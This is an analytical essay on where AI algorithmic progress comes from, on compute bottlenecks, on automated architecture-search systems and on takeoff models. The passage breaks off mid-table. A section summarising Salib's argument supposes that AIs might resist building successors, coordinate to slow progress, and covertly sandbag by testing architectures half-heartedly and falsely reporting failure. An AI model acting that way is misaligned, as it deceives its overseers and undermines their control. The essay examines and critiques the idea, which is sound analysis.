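According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

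They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. In a small transformer, most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Even when they included published estimates for innovations they had not tested, such as better training data, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

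Next, they trained a range of sizes of both transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the loss curves gives a ratio of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. The curve for a transformer with older components had nearly the same slope as the curve for a modern one, so the later component changes they tested lowered the curve without making it much steeper.

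Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The move from LSTMs to transformers, a 352-fold gain, makes up 72% of the explained gain. (The gains multiply, so they calculate shares from logarithms.) Another change that matters more at larger scale, a new balance between model size and training text, brings the share to 88%. An influential 2020 study had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models and less into more training text. A 2022 study found that the two should grow equally. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the 2020 study, which had misled much of the field for about two years.

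The 2023 figure of 352 is much less certain than the figure of 29 because it extrapolates far beyond the largest transformer in these experiments, which had 29 million weights. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates for both designs, but they point out that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Some of the transformer's measured advantage may therefore come from increasing returns.

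One change of architecture seems to have mattered more than all the component changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, and they suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. A single transition can't show how often such gains occur, but it is a good reason to test more than variations on the transformer.

The next big gain may be harder to recognise than the transformer, which was already well ahead at small sizes. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in small tests, or even worse than the existing one. In 2017, researchers might have dropped an equally good design that did worse in small tests. A shortage of compute could therefore prevent researchers from discovering an improvement as well as from using it.

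These results also make it harder to use efficiency figures to measure architectural change. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% in efficiency each year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer. Measured efficiency can therefore rise quickly while the turnover rate μ is zero, because companies are getting more out of an old discovery by training larger models.

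### What a successful search might cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's frontier training run costs $1 billion and a serious test of a new architecture costs 1% of that, or $10 million. If one candidate in 50 succeeds, the company spends an average of $500 million on tests for each success. A design that doubles efficiency would let the company train an equally good model for half the price, saving $500 million, so the search would break even on a single run. If one candidate in 20 succeeds, each success costs an average of $200 million and the company comes out $300 million ahead.

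More generally, if a test costs a share t of a full run and a successful design makes training g times as efficient, the search pays for itself on one run when the success rate is above

t/(1 − 1/g).

With t at 1%, a design that doubles efficiency requires a success rate of 2%. A 10% improvement requires 11%, or about one in nine. A company can therefore justify long shots only if the potential gain is large or if it can use the new design many times. If it also used the design from the first example for two more runs of the same size, it would save $1.5 billion in total, and one success in 150 tests would be enough.

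The calculation leaves out the cost of new software and the risk that a design passes the 1% test but fails at full scale. If a tenth of the designs that pass then fail and waste an entire run, that adds an expected loss of $100 million to each attempt.

Cheap screening greatly reduces the cost, even when it is unreliable. Suppose the company first gives all 50 candidates a $100,000 test and then gives the best ten a $10 million test. That costs $105 million. If the small tests wrongly eliminate half of the good designs, the company needs an average of two rounds per success, which cost $210 million, still less than half the original $500 million. But the small tests will tend to eliminate designs whose curves start high and fall steeply, and those designs could be the most valuable.

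Automated researchers can't reduce these costs just by having more ideas. A thousand candidates with the same one-in-50 success rate would cost $10 billion to test seriously. To lower the cost of each success, the researchers would have to pick better candidates or get better at predicting from small models how large ones will perform.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

Whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about 2% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute eventually stops helping.

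Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they used raw compute as the input, which implies that labour could easily replace compute, but −0.10 when they used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

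The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the size of the largest models became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards compute as its price fell, as they would if it could replace staff. Experiments at the largest size became more expensive because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest model needs 1,000 times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs 100 times as much. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on such experiments as the price rises, they probably can't use staff instead.

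Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption effectively fixes the number of frontier-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the estimate were correct.

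Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had challenged the idea of a compute bottleneck a few months earlier in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone, and calculates how fast research could go with unlimited labour and fixed compute. If both inputs start out equally important, the maximum is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the current speed, for any σ below 1. Research would not speed up at all at σ = 0, and could at most double in speed at 0.5. The limit is between five and six times the current speed at 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, and 32 times at 0.83.

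Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make all the software more efficient. Factories have fewer such opportunities, and studies of factories consider only extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing estimate, but Davidson's own figure is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

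Davidson also argues that research needs compute only as a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Davidson also points out that over the previous decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible frontier-size experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

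Both answers are less convincing for new architectures than for AI research in general. Small tests work well for component changes, which gave similar gains at every size Gundlach and colleagues tried, but are least reliable for designs whose scaling curves cross. Measured efficiency may have kept rising over the past decade because larger runs got more out of the transformer, even if researchers were making fewer important discoveries.

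Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growing compute inflates measured algorithmic progress but expects the effect to be small. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the old ones need only 2.5 times as much compute to match them. In this example, a year's growth in compute accounts for a modest part of the measured gain.

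This is a reasonable correction to the average rate of progress, if companies measure it year by year. It doesn't help a company find a design that starts to outperform others only at 100 times the compute of its largest test. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed to check the argument.

Recent evidence from Anthropic hasn't settled the dispute. METR attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs quadruple, progress is four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone would make it only about 2.1 times as fast. On this account, AI labour speeds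 up research, but much of the benefit depends on running more experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a direct test, which would be more informative than another analysis of company budgets. Research teams would be randomly assigned different compute budgets. If teams with a tenth of the usual compute found nearly as many improvements that still worked in large models, labour would be a good substitute for experiments. To address lock-in, the trial should count new architectures separately from component changes.

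### Small training runs and large research budgets

In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that its training runs were smaller than outsiders had thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms and not just more compute, but that compute remains an important foundation of AI research (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

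Research can need a lot of compute even when training runs are small, because a company may have to run many experiments to discover an algorithm that lets the final run use little compute. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes the cost of serving customers as well as research, but the 50 tests in the illustration would cost only about 5% of it.

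McCandlish also said that progress could accelerate as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much, as IT之家 reports.

New architectures would be easier to prove if training runs stopped growing. If a company's research compute quadruples while its final runs stay the same size, it can run four times as many full-size tests. Whitfill and Wu assumed that the number of full-size tests a company can run stays constant, and Davidson thought it had been falling. At a company like Anthropic, it may now be rising. Even a test with 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation run uses 10²⁴ operations, about 77 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of notable models in 2023. A test of that size would reveal many crossings that were once out of reach.

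However, Kaplan's figures also show that testing pretraining alone may be inadequate. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes later. Architecture researchers usually measure loss at the end of pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. These comparisons are rough because data and test settings differed, but two architectures with equal losses might respond differently to reinforcement learning, and a company would have to pay for that stage as well to find out.

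Tests also take time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists training time as a separate obstacle, since each new generation of models could take months to train. A company with enough chips can test 50 architectures at once. But if each full-size test takes three months and each round builds on the results of the last, the company can complete only four rounds a year, however quickly its AI researchers think.

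## What automated architecture research has found, and where it stays narrow

People who automate architecture research mostly have their AI systems work on small models, because full-size tests are slow and expensive. At those sizes, the systems have found many designs that beat human ones, but nearly all are close variants of existing human designs.

### ASI-ARCH

Programs that search for architectures are about ten years old. At first, people wrote a menu of parts and the program looked for a good combination. A language model can also write the code for parts that aren't on the menu. The best-known system of this kind is ASI-ARCH, which a group based mostly in Shanghai announced in July 2025 (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*). It looks for better forms of linear attention by repeating four steps.

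1. **Proposal.** A language model takes one of the ten best designs so far, writes the code for a changed version and explains why the change should help. It can draw on summaries of earlier experiments and about 150 notes on human research. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat old ideas or contain faulty code.
2. **Experiment.** The system trains a small model with the new design and tests it. If the run crashes, another language model reads the error message and repairs the code.
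3. **Analysis.** A language model compares the result with those of similar designs and writes down what seems to have helped or hurt.
4. **Update.** The result and the analysis go into a shared memory, and the best designs become starting points for later proposals.

Each design's score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first depends on the improvement in loss and the second on the improvement in benchmark results. The third is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty, simplicity and efficiency.

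ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights, averaging under six GPU-hours each. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet, the linear-attention baseline. The team retrained about 150 of these designs at 340 million weights, and 105 achieved what it considers state-of-the-art results for linear attention at that size. It then trained five of them at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, beating DeltaNet by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba-2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

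These figures probably overstate the practical gain. On average, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search but by only 0.29 on six new ones. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly. All the models trained on the same amount of text, but in the time the finalists needed, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more and might have matched their scores. The average is also sensitive to single tests. Gated DeltaNet, which several large hybrids use, scored 0.58 points below plain DeltaNet, mostly because of one set of yes-or-no questions.

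### What people had already decided

No person took part in ASI-ARCH's loop, but people had already chosen the family of designs, the baseline, the training text, the tests and the scoring formula. These choices left little room for a large departure.

Some of the limits come from the system's detailed rules. It stopped any run that trained more than twice as slowly as the baseline, so it would have dropped a good design that was slow only because it lacked fast kernels. It also discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that a bug had let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. In a later comparison, DeltaNet's loss at the smallest size was 4.39, so the system would have thrown out anything below about 3.95. This rule was probably sensible, because a bug is much more likely than a breakthrough, but an automated laboratory that never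 checks such cases will also miss a real breakthrough. The language-model judge used a scale on which DeltaNet scored 5 and Gated DeltaNet, which people had already published, scored the maximum of 10, so no new design could score higher than Gated DeltaNet.

Xu and colleagues also used a language model to trace the ideas behind each design. It attributed 51.7% of the ideas to human papers, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to neither. For the 105 best designs, it attributed only 6.6% to neither. Those designs relied heavily on gates and convolutions, which researchers have used for decades, and rarely on unusual components.

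The number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. This holds at least for improvements to DeltaNet, and some of the lessons carry over to other designs. When the system applied them to three related families, average scores rose by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. But a developer needs only one or two of the 105 designs, and the count would have been the same if all of them had been minor variations on each other.

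### A team of sixteen

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a later search with a more careful comparison. The search used a team of 16 AI researchers, all copies of GPT-6 Astra. Each one got a profile of a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, with that field's equations, typical mistakes and ways of approaching a problem. The researchers shared their results but kept private notes. In each of 80 rounds, an algorithm chose one researcher to make a proposal, favouring those with recent successes but still giving the others turns.

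The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2, which stores information about earlier text in a matrix. The winning design adds a vector that supplies the same background information to every query. When their combined prediction is wrong, the model corrects the vector first and then adjusts the matrix to reduce the remaining error. One researcher introduced the vector, building on an earlier paper, and another changed what it represented. A researcher with a background in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which made it worse at finding facts in the text, so another researcher reversed the order.

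At 1.3 billion weights and with equal training compute, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, including common-sense questions, where its accuracy was 54.5% against 52.7%. This is stronger evidence than ASI-ARCH's because a slower or larger design gained no advantage from extra computing. However, the new design's lead on tests of finding facts planted in a long text shrank from four points at 150 million weights to 0.4 at 1.3 billion.

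### Is the AI better than chance?

A random search can also find good designs, so it is unclear how much the language model's judgement contributes. Wijaya (2026) examined this in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, using 3,106 short training runs on models with about 8.6 million weights. One agent could change anything in the training program. Another could change settings such as the learning rate, but not the architecture. A third search picked architectures at random from a list, and a fixed model served as the baseline. The table gives average losses in bits per byte, where lower is better, for English text and for molecules written as strings of characters.

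| What could change | English text | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.153 | 0.596 |
| Settings only | 1.147 | 0.581 |
| Architecture and settings | 1.123 | 0.586 |

On English text, architecture changes accounted for 81% of the improvement. On molecules, the agent did slightly worse when it could change the architecture, though the difference in final loss might be due to chance. Wijaya's explanation is that the original design already suited the simple strings that represent molecules, so the agent wasted experiments on changing it.

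The agent clearly outperformed random search on molecules but not on English, where random search sometimes found a good architecture. With only three random-search runs and five agent runs, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. It also trained each model for five minutes, and rankings at that point correlated only moderately (0.54) with rankings after two hours.

The agent arrived at different designs for English, molecules and proteins, but most of them worked about equally well when Wijaya swapped them between the three. The differences are therefore probably due more to the agent's early experiments than to the data, which is a harmless, first-degree form of path dependence. The one noticeable exception was the protein design, which did 0.8% worse on English than the design from the English search, a gap equal to about 30% of the agent's gain on English.

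### One agent for ten weeks

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) asked a single agent to improve an unusual image-recognition transformer, and it ran about a hundred experiments over ten weeks. Attention in this model compares channels, which are different features of the whole image, whereas attention in a normal vision transformer compares parts of the image.

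On a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. About 80% of that gain came from the first idea that worked, adding feed-forward layers, which the 2017 transformer already had. Later in the first phase, only six of the agent's 29 experiments helped, by an average of 0.17 points each. On the larger ImageNet collection, 18 experiments added a total of 0.26 points.

Transformers usually use several attention heads, but the agent twice found by experiment that a single head worked better for channel attention, and it kept the single head. Other researchers had already reached a similar conclusion.

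### Changing a network while it trains

In all these searches, the AI system settles on a design before training begins. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the company doubleAI, reports on an attempt to let an agent intervene during training. The agent examines the network's internal state, works out what the network is failing to learn, and inserts small programs as new layers. Ordinary training continues around them and adjusts how much the network relies on each program.

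In one experiment, a transformer learned to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. The inserted programs raised its accuracy on those missing sizes from 33% to 79%. In another, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and modified itself by adding a layer that reads its internal state. Its score on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%.

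This is a company's account of its own early results. Classical algorithms are also an unusually favourable case, because a short program can implement them exactly. doubleAI acknowledges that code can't capture the statistical patterns in large collections of text, which are most of what a language model learns. The DeepSeek result is more interesting because no single short rule solves all competition problems.

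### How far the designs depart from the transformer

The four grades of change give a rough measure of what each AI system added to the design that people gave it.

| Search | What people supplied | What the AI system changed | Grade of the AI system's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | DeltaNet | Gates and extra paths around the memory | Changed component |
| Team of sixteen | Gated DeltaNet-2 | A second memory and the order of updates | Changed component |
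| Molecules and text | Small transformer | Shared keys and values, gated feed-forward layers | Changed component |
| Ten-week agent | Transformer with attention between channels | Feed-forward layers, a cheaper form of attention | Changed component |
| Agent during training | Transformer | Programs inserted as layers | Changed component, but also a different way of learning |

A model built only from DeltaNet layers has no full attention, so it counts as replacing attention. But people made that change, and the AI systems refined it. The agent that works during training comes closest to the fourth grade because it can alter the data, the training objective and the rule for updating weights, though the finished network is still a transformer with extra parts.

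None of these designs has raised the turnover rate μ, which counts major changes in frontier models. But they show that AI systems can carry out the whole cycle of architecture research at small scale. That was much less clear in December 2025, when Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, described the search for AI that improves its own architecture as still in its infancy.

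Agents have done worse at more open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a July 2026 test in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) of Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from early results on a different test. The successful searches above all had a score that a computer could calculate within hours or days, whereas a question such as "what should replace attention?" has no such score.

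### Habits from the literature

Language models learn from a literature in which the transformer is standard, which can lead them to favor familiar ideas. The ten-week agent showed signs of this. Once it could search the literature, it kept returning to a small set of well-known papers and rarely used recent or little-cited ones. Its instructions listed state-space layers and linear attention as possible directions, but it didn't try either until people pressed it to. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports similar habits in six models that Epoch AI tested on its own everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and on research tasks they reused existing ideas and tended to rely on their first attempt.

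They also preferred their own output to better human work. That is a problem for a laboratory such as ASI-ARCH, where language models both propose designs and judge them. If the proposer and the judge share a preference, it counts against unfamiliar ideas at both stages.

It is hard to tell whether agents try gates and convolutions first out of habit or good judgement. Researchers use these components so often because they work, and a human expert with a limited budget would probably start with them too. To find out, researchers would have to force an agent to spend part of its budget on unfamiliar ideas and compare their success rate with that of familiar ones.

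### Shared taste

A thousand copies of one model may keep producing the same ideas because they all had the same training, unlike a thousand human researchers, who were each educated differently.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several research topics and found that only about 200 per topic were distinct. Yet expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, on average, than those of human researchers. These findings are compatible, because an idea may be new to a reviewer even if the model has produced it 20 times. Newer models may produce fewer duplicates, but the experiment suggests that the number of ideas an AI proposes is a poor measure of how widely it searches.

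Models can also tend toward the same kind of solution. In *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, Loo and Braga-Neto (2026) simulated a community of AI laboratories that could use five types of building block to design networks for solving physics equations. In 99.8% of 4,817 decisions, the language models chose to combine blocks of different types, so the winning designs were all hybrids. When simple rules replaced the language models, the community often settled on a single type, with about the same accuracy. The language models therefore produced more varied networks while making the same choice almost every time, partly because their prompt told them to preserve diversity when the laboratories became too similar.

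AI can narrow research even if people choose the questions. In the large study *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. A likely reason is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful, so they draw people towards established topics.

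Most of those tools were much simpler than today's agents, and a 5% contraction is modest. But the same pull exists in architecture research. Linear attention is convenient for automated research because it has many published baselines and a new version can be tested on a small model within hours. That may be why two of the largest projects chose it.

### Quick, measurable gains

The ten-week agent kept a change if it improved the score and undid it otherwise. An agent following this rule can reach a better design only through steps that are each an improvement. Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by half a point on their own but raise it by two points together. The agent would try each one separately and undo both. A new architecture often needs several changes at once, so such a rule will often miss it.

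Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to this rule, which they had written themselves, and some of it to the agent. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small proposals for several turns, even though its instructions allowed another bold one. Near the end, it wrote in its notes that it should move to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another variation on the current design. This attribution is tentative because the study covered one agent on one problem, and nobody repeated the run under a different rule.

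The choice of measure also affects which architecture wins. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with a score based only on how well the models predicted text, the winner was much better at predicting the last words of passages but worse at common-sense questions and at finding planted facts. An automated laboratory that optimises only this score could therefore reject an architecture with better memory, and would do so more consistently than people who sometimes overrule their metrics.

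### Would an AI want to build its successor?

These habits might stop automated researchers from finding a new architecture, and they might also be reluctant to look for one. Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI would have the same reasons people have to fear a more capable AI.

The usual case for that fear has three parts. A very capable AI could have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. And nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Salib points out that none of this depends on the designer being human. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable one and copies its own goal into it. If that goal counts only the clips an AI makes itself, the first AI now has to compete for steel with the more capable one.

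The first AI could try to avoid this by improving itself instead of building a successor. Salib thinks it would still face the problem, because the improved version might develop different intermediate aims. In a shorter version of the argument, Salib adds that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so the original couldn't rely on its later self to undo the mistake. It would also have trouble predicting when its goals were about to change.

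Whether an AI then improves itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the danger and align the improved version with its own goals. If it can align a successor before it can build one, it has little to fear. If it can build one but doesn't see the danger, it will go ahead. Salib considers a third order most likely, in which an AI recognises the danger well before it can solve alignment, because people of ordinary intelligence can understand the risk but the best researchers haven't solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way", and argues that AIs could cooperate to avoid a race more easily than people can.

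If this is right, the reluctance should be strongest for new architectures. An AI might accept a faster kernel, which doesn't change its goals, but resist a new design whose behaviour it can't predict. It could resist covertly, for example by testing unfamiliar architectures half-heartedly and reporting that they had failed.

By contrast, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that benefit but thinks the harm to the AI from a misaligned successor would usually outweigh it. Which matters more depends on details such as how simple the AI's goal is, since a simple goal may be easier to pass on intact.

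For now, the argument's weakest assumption is that AIs have stable goals of their own and a say in whether to build a successor. People still set the priorities at AI companies, and a company could replace a model that refused to do the work. The experiments above offer little evidence either way. Most of the agents worked on tiny networks that posed no threat to them. DeepSeek did modify itself, but only by adding a layer to improve its mathematics. Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't refute Salib's prediction either, because it happened under human direction.

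### Can instructions widen the search?

Many of these limits come from how people set up the search, so people can change them. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who repeated their search without giving the 16 copies different disciplines. They scored designs on a combination of text prediction, common sense and recall, with Gated DeltaNet-2 at zero. The best design scored 1.04 with disciplines and 0.54 without them. The search without disciplines found its best design in round 22 and never improved on it, while the search with them was still making progress in round 68.

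Each version ran only once, so luck may account for part of the difference. Removing the researchers' private notes hurt the results almost as much, with a best score of 0.56, which suggests that an AI researcher also needs time to develop an unusual idea. Still, copies of a model need only a few pages of background reading to think differently, whereas a human laboratory would have to hire 16 specialists.

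The ten-week agent responded to instructions too. At first, 5% of its proposals changed the model's code, and the rest adjusted settings. After people gave it access to the literature, allowed it to edit the code and asked for new mechanisms, that share rose to 76%. Later they listed five directions for bolder work, and the agent tried versions of all five. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest also requiring a completely new mechanism every few experiments and developing several designs in parallel.

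However, people wrote the list of five, and an instruction to explore is most useful when someone already has a rough idea of where to look. Weston and Foerster think teams of people and AI will find the missing paradigm shifts sooner than AI alone, and the agent's record so far is consistent with that.

Mathematics gives the strongest reason to doubt that AI systems doing research can only rearrange what they have read. Two results there go beyond small variations on known methods that score slightly better on a benchmark. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had believed was the limit. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades, by constructing a counterexample, according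 to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

A mathematician can test a strange idea by completing a proof, which a computer can check cheaply, but testing a strange architecture proposed by an AI may take a training run that costs millions of dollars. The AI's developer therefore has a reason to ask for safer proposals, even if the AI can make bolder ones.

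## What faster architecture changes would do to takeoff speed

If developers funded bolder proposals and some worked, they might change architectures every year or two instead of once a decade. A useful baseline for judging how much that would add to takeoff speed is how fast automated research might go without more frequent changes.

### Forethought's model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, models progress from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research. It assumes that a company can then replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. It also assumes that nobody pauses for safety checks and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software, including data and training methods as well as algorithms. Better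 software gives the company more AI research labour, which improves the software again. Davidson and Daniel Eth had argued earlier in 2025 that this loop could accelerate, and the later paper estimates how fast and how far it would go.

The model's central equation gives the growth rate of software, S, from research labour, L, and compute for experiments, C:

growth rate of S ∝ (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ / S^β.

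The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder improvements get once people have found the easy ones. Since C is fixed and L grows in proportion to S, the growth rate varies with S^(λα−β). It rises over time if λα is larger than β, that is, if r = λα/β is above 1.

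r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2. At that value, each doubling of software takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce also doubles each time. If twice the workforce did twice the research, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last. Duplicated work and the fixed supply of experiments cut that saving to about 3%. That would still halve the doubling time after 20 doublings. With the same limits but an r of 0.6, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

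The estimate of r starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought raises this to 4, because efficient training also produces more capable models and because fine-tuning and similar methods add further gains. It then cuts the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines on which to discover new algorithms, and to 1.2 because easy improvements will run out before full automation arrives. The second cut matters most for new architectures, since some designs show their advantage only at a scale nobody has tried before. So many adjustments make the result very uncertain, and Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

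Software can't improve forever, so the model has a ceiling. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, while a person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴. Allowing for error, the gap is two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Better data, and learning algorithms free of biological constraints, might add another four to ten, for a total of six to sixteen. Forethought admits that much of this is guesswork. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude away, progress would stop accelerating once efficiency had improved about 70-fold, though it would continue at a declining pace.

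The last important input is the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Forethought's median is eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. Running the model many times with different inputs gives these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

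Roughly three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to growth in compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would need six years' worth of software progress to match the progress of those three years.

The model treats labour as a partial substitute for experiments, so people who expect severe compute bottlenecks would lower all four figures. It also assumes that progress follows smooth trends. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption leaves out the possibilities that very capable AI discovers a radically different paradigm, or that the current paradigm stops producing gains soon after full automation. Lock-in could slow takeoff most in the second case. If automated researchers used up the transformer's potential and could not switch to another architecture, r would fall early and the explosion would fizzle.

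A paradigm shift is also their most plausible route to 30 years of progress in one year. Effective compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year. Thirty years at that rate would be 30 orders of magnitude, nearly twice the highest ceiling in the model, so a speed-up of that size would need a kind of progress that effective compute doesn't measure.

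### What more frequent changes would add

A less radical possibility is that architectures change more often and each change makes training more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that each major change multiplies efficiency by 10. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains of 8-fold and 29-fold for the move from LSTMs to transformers, so 10 is plausible for a rare success. With μ changes a year, efficiency then grows by a further factor of 10^μ a year. That factor is 1.33 with one change every eight years and 10 with one every year.

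| Efficiency gain from each change | One change every eight years | One a year | Four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
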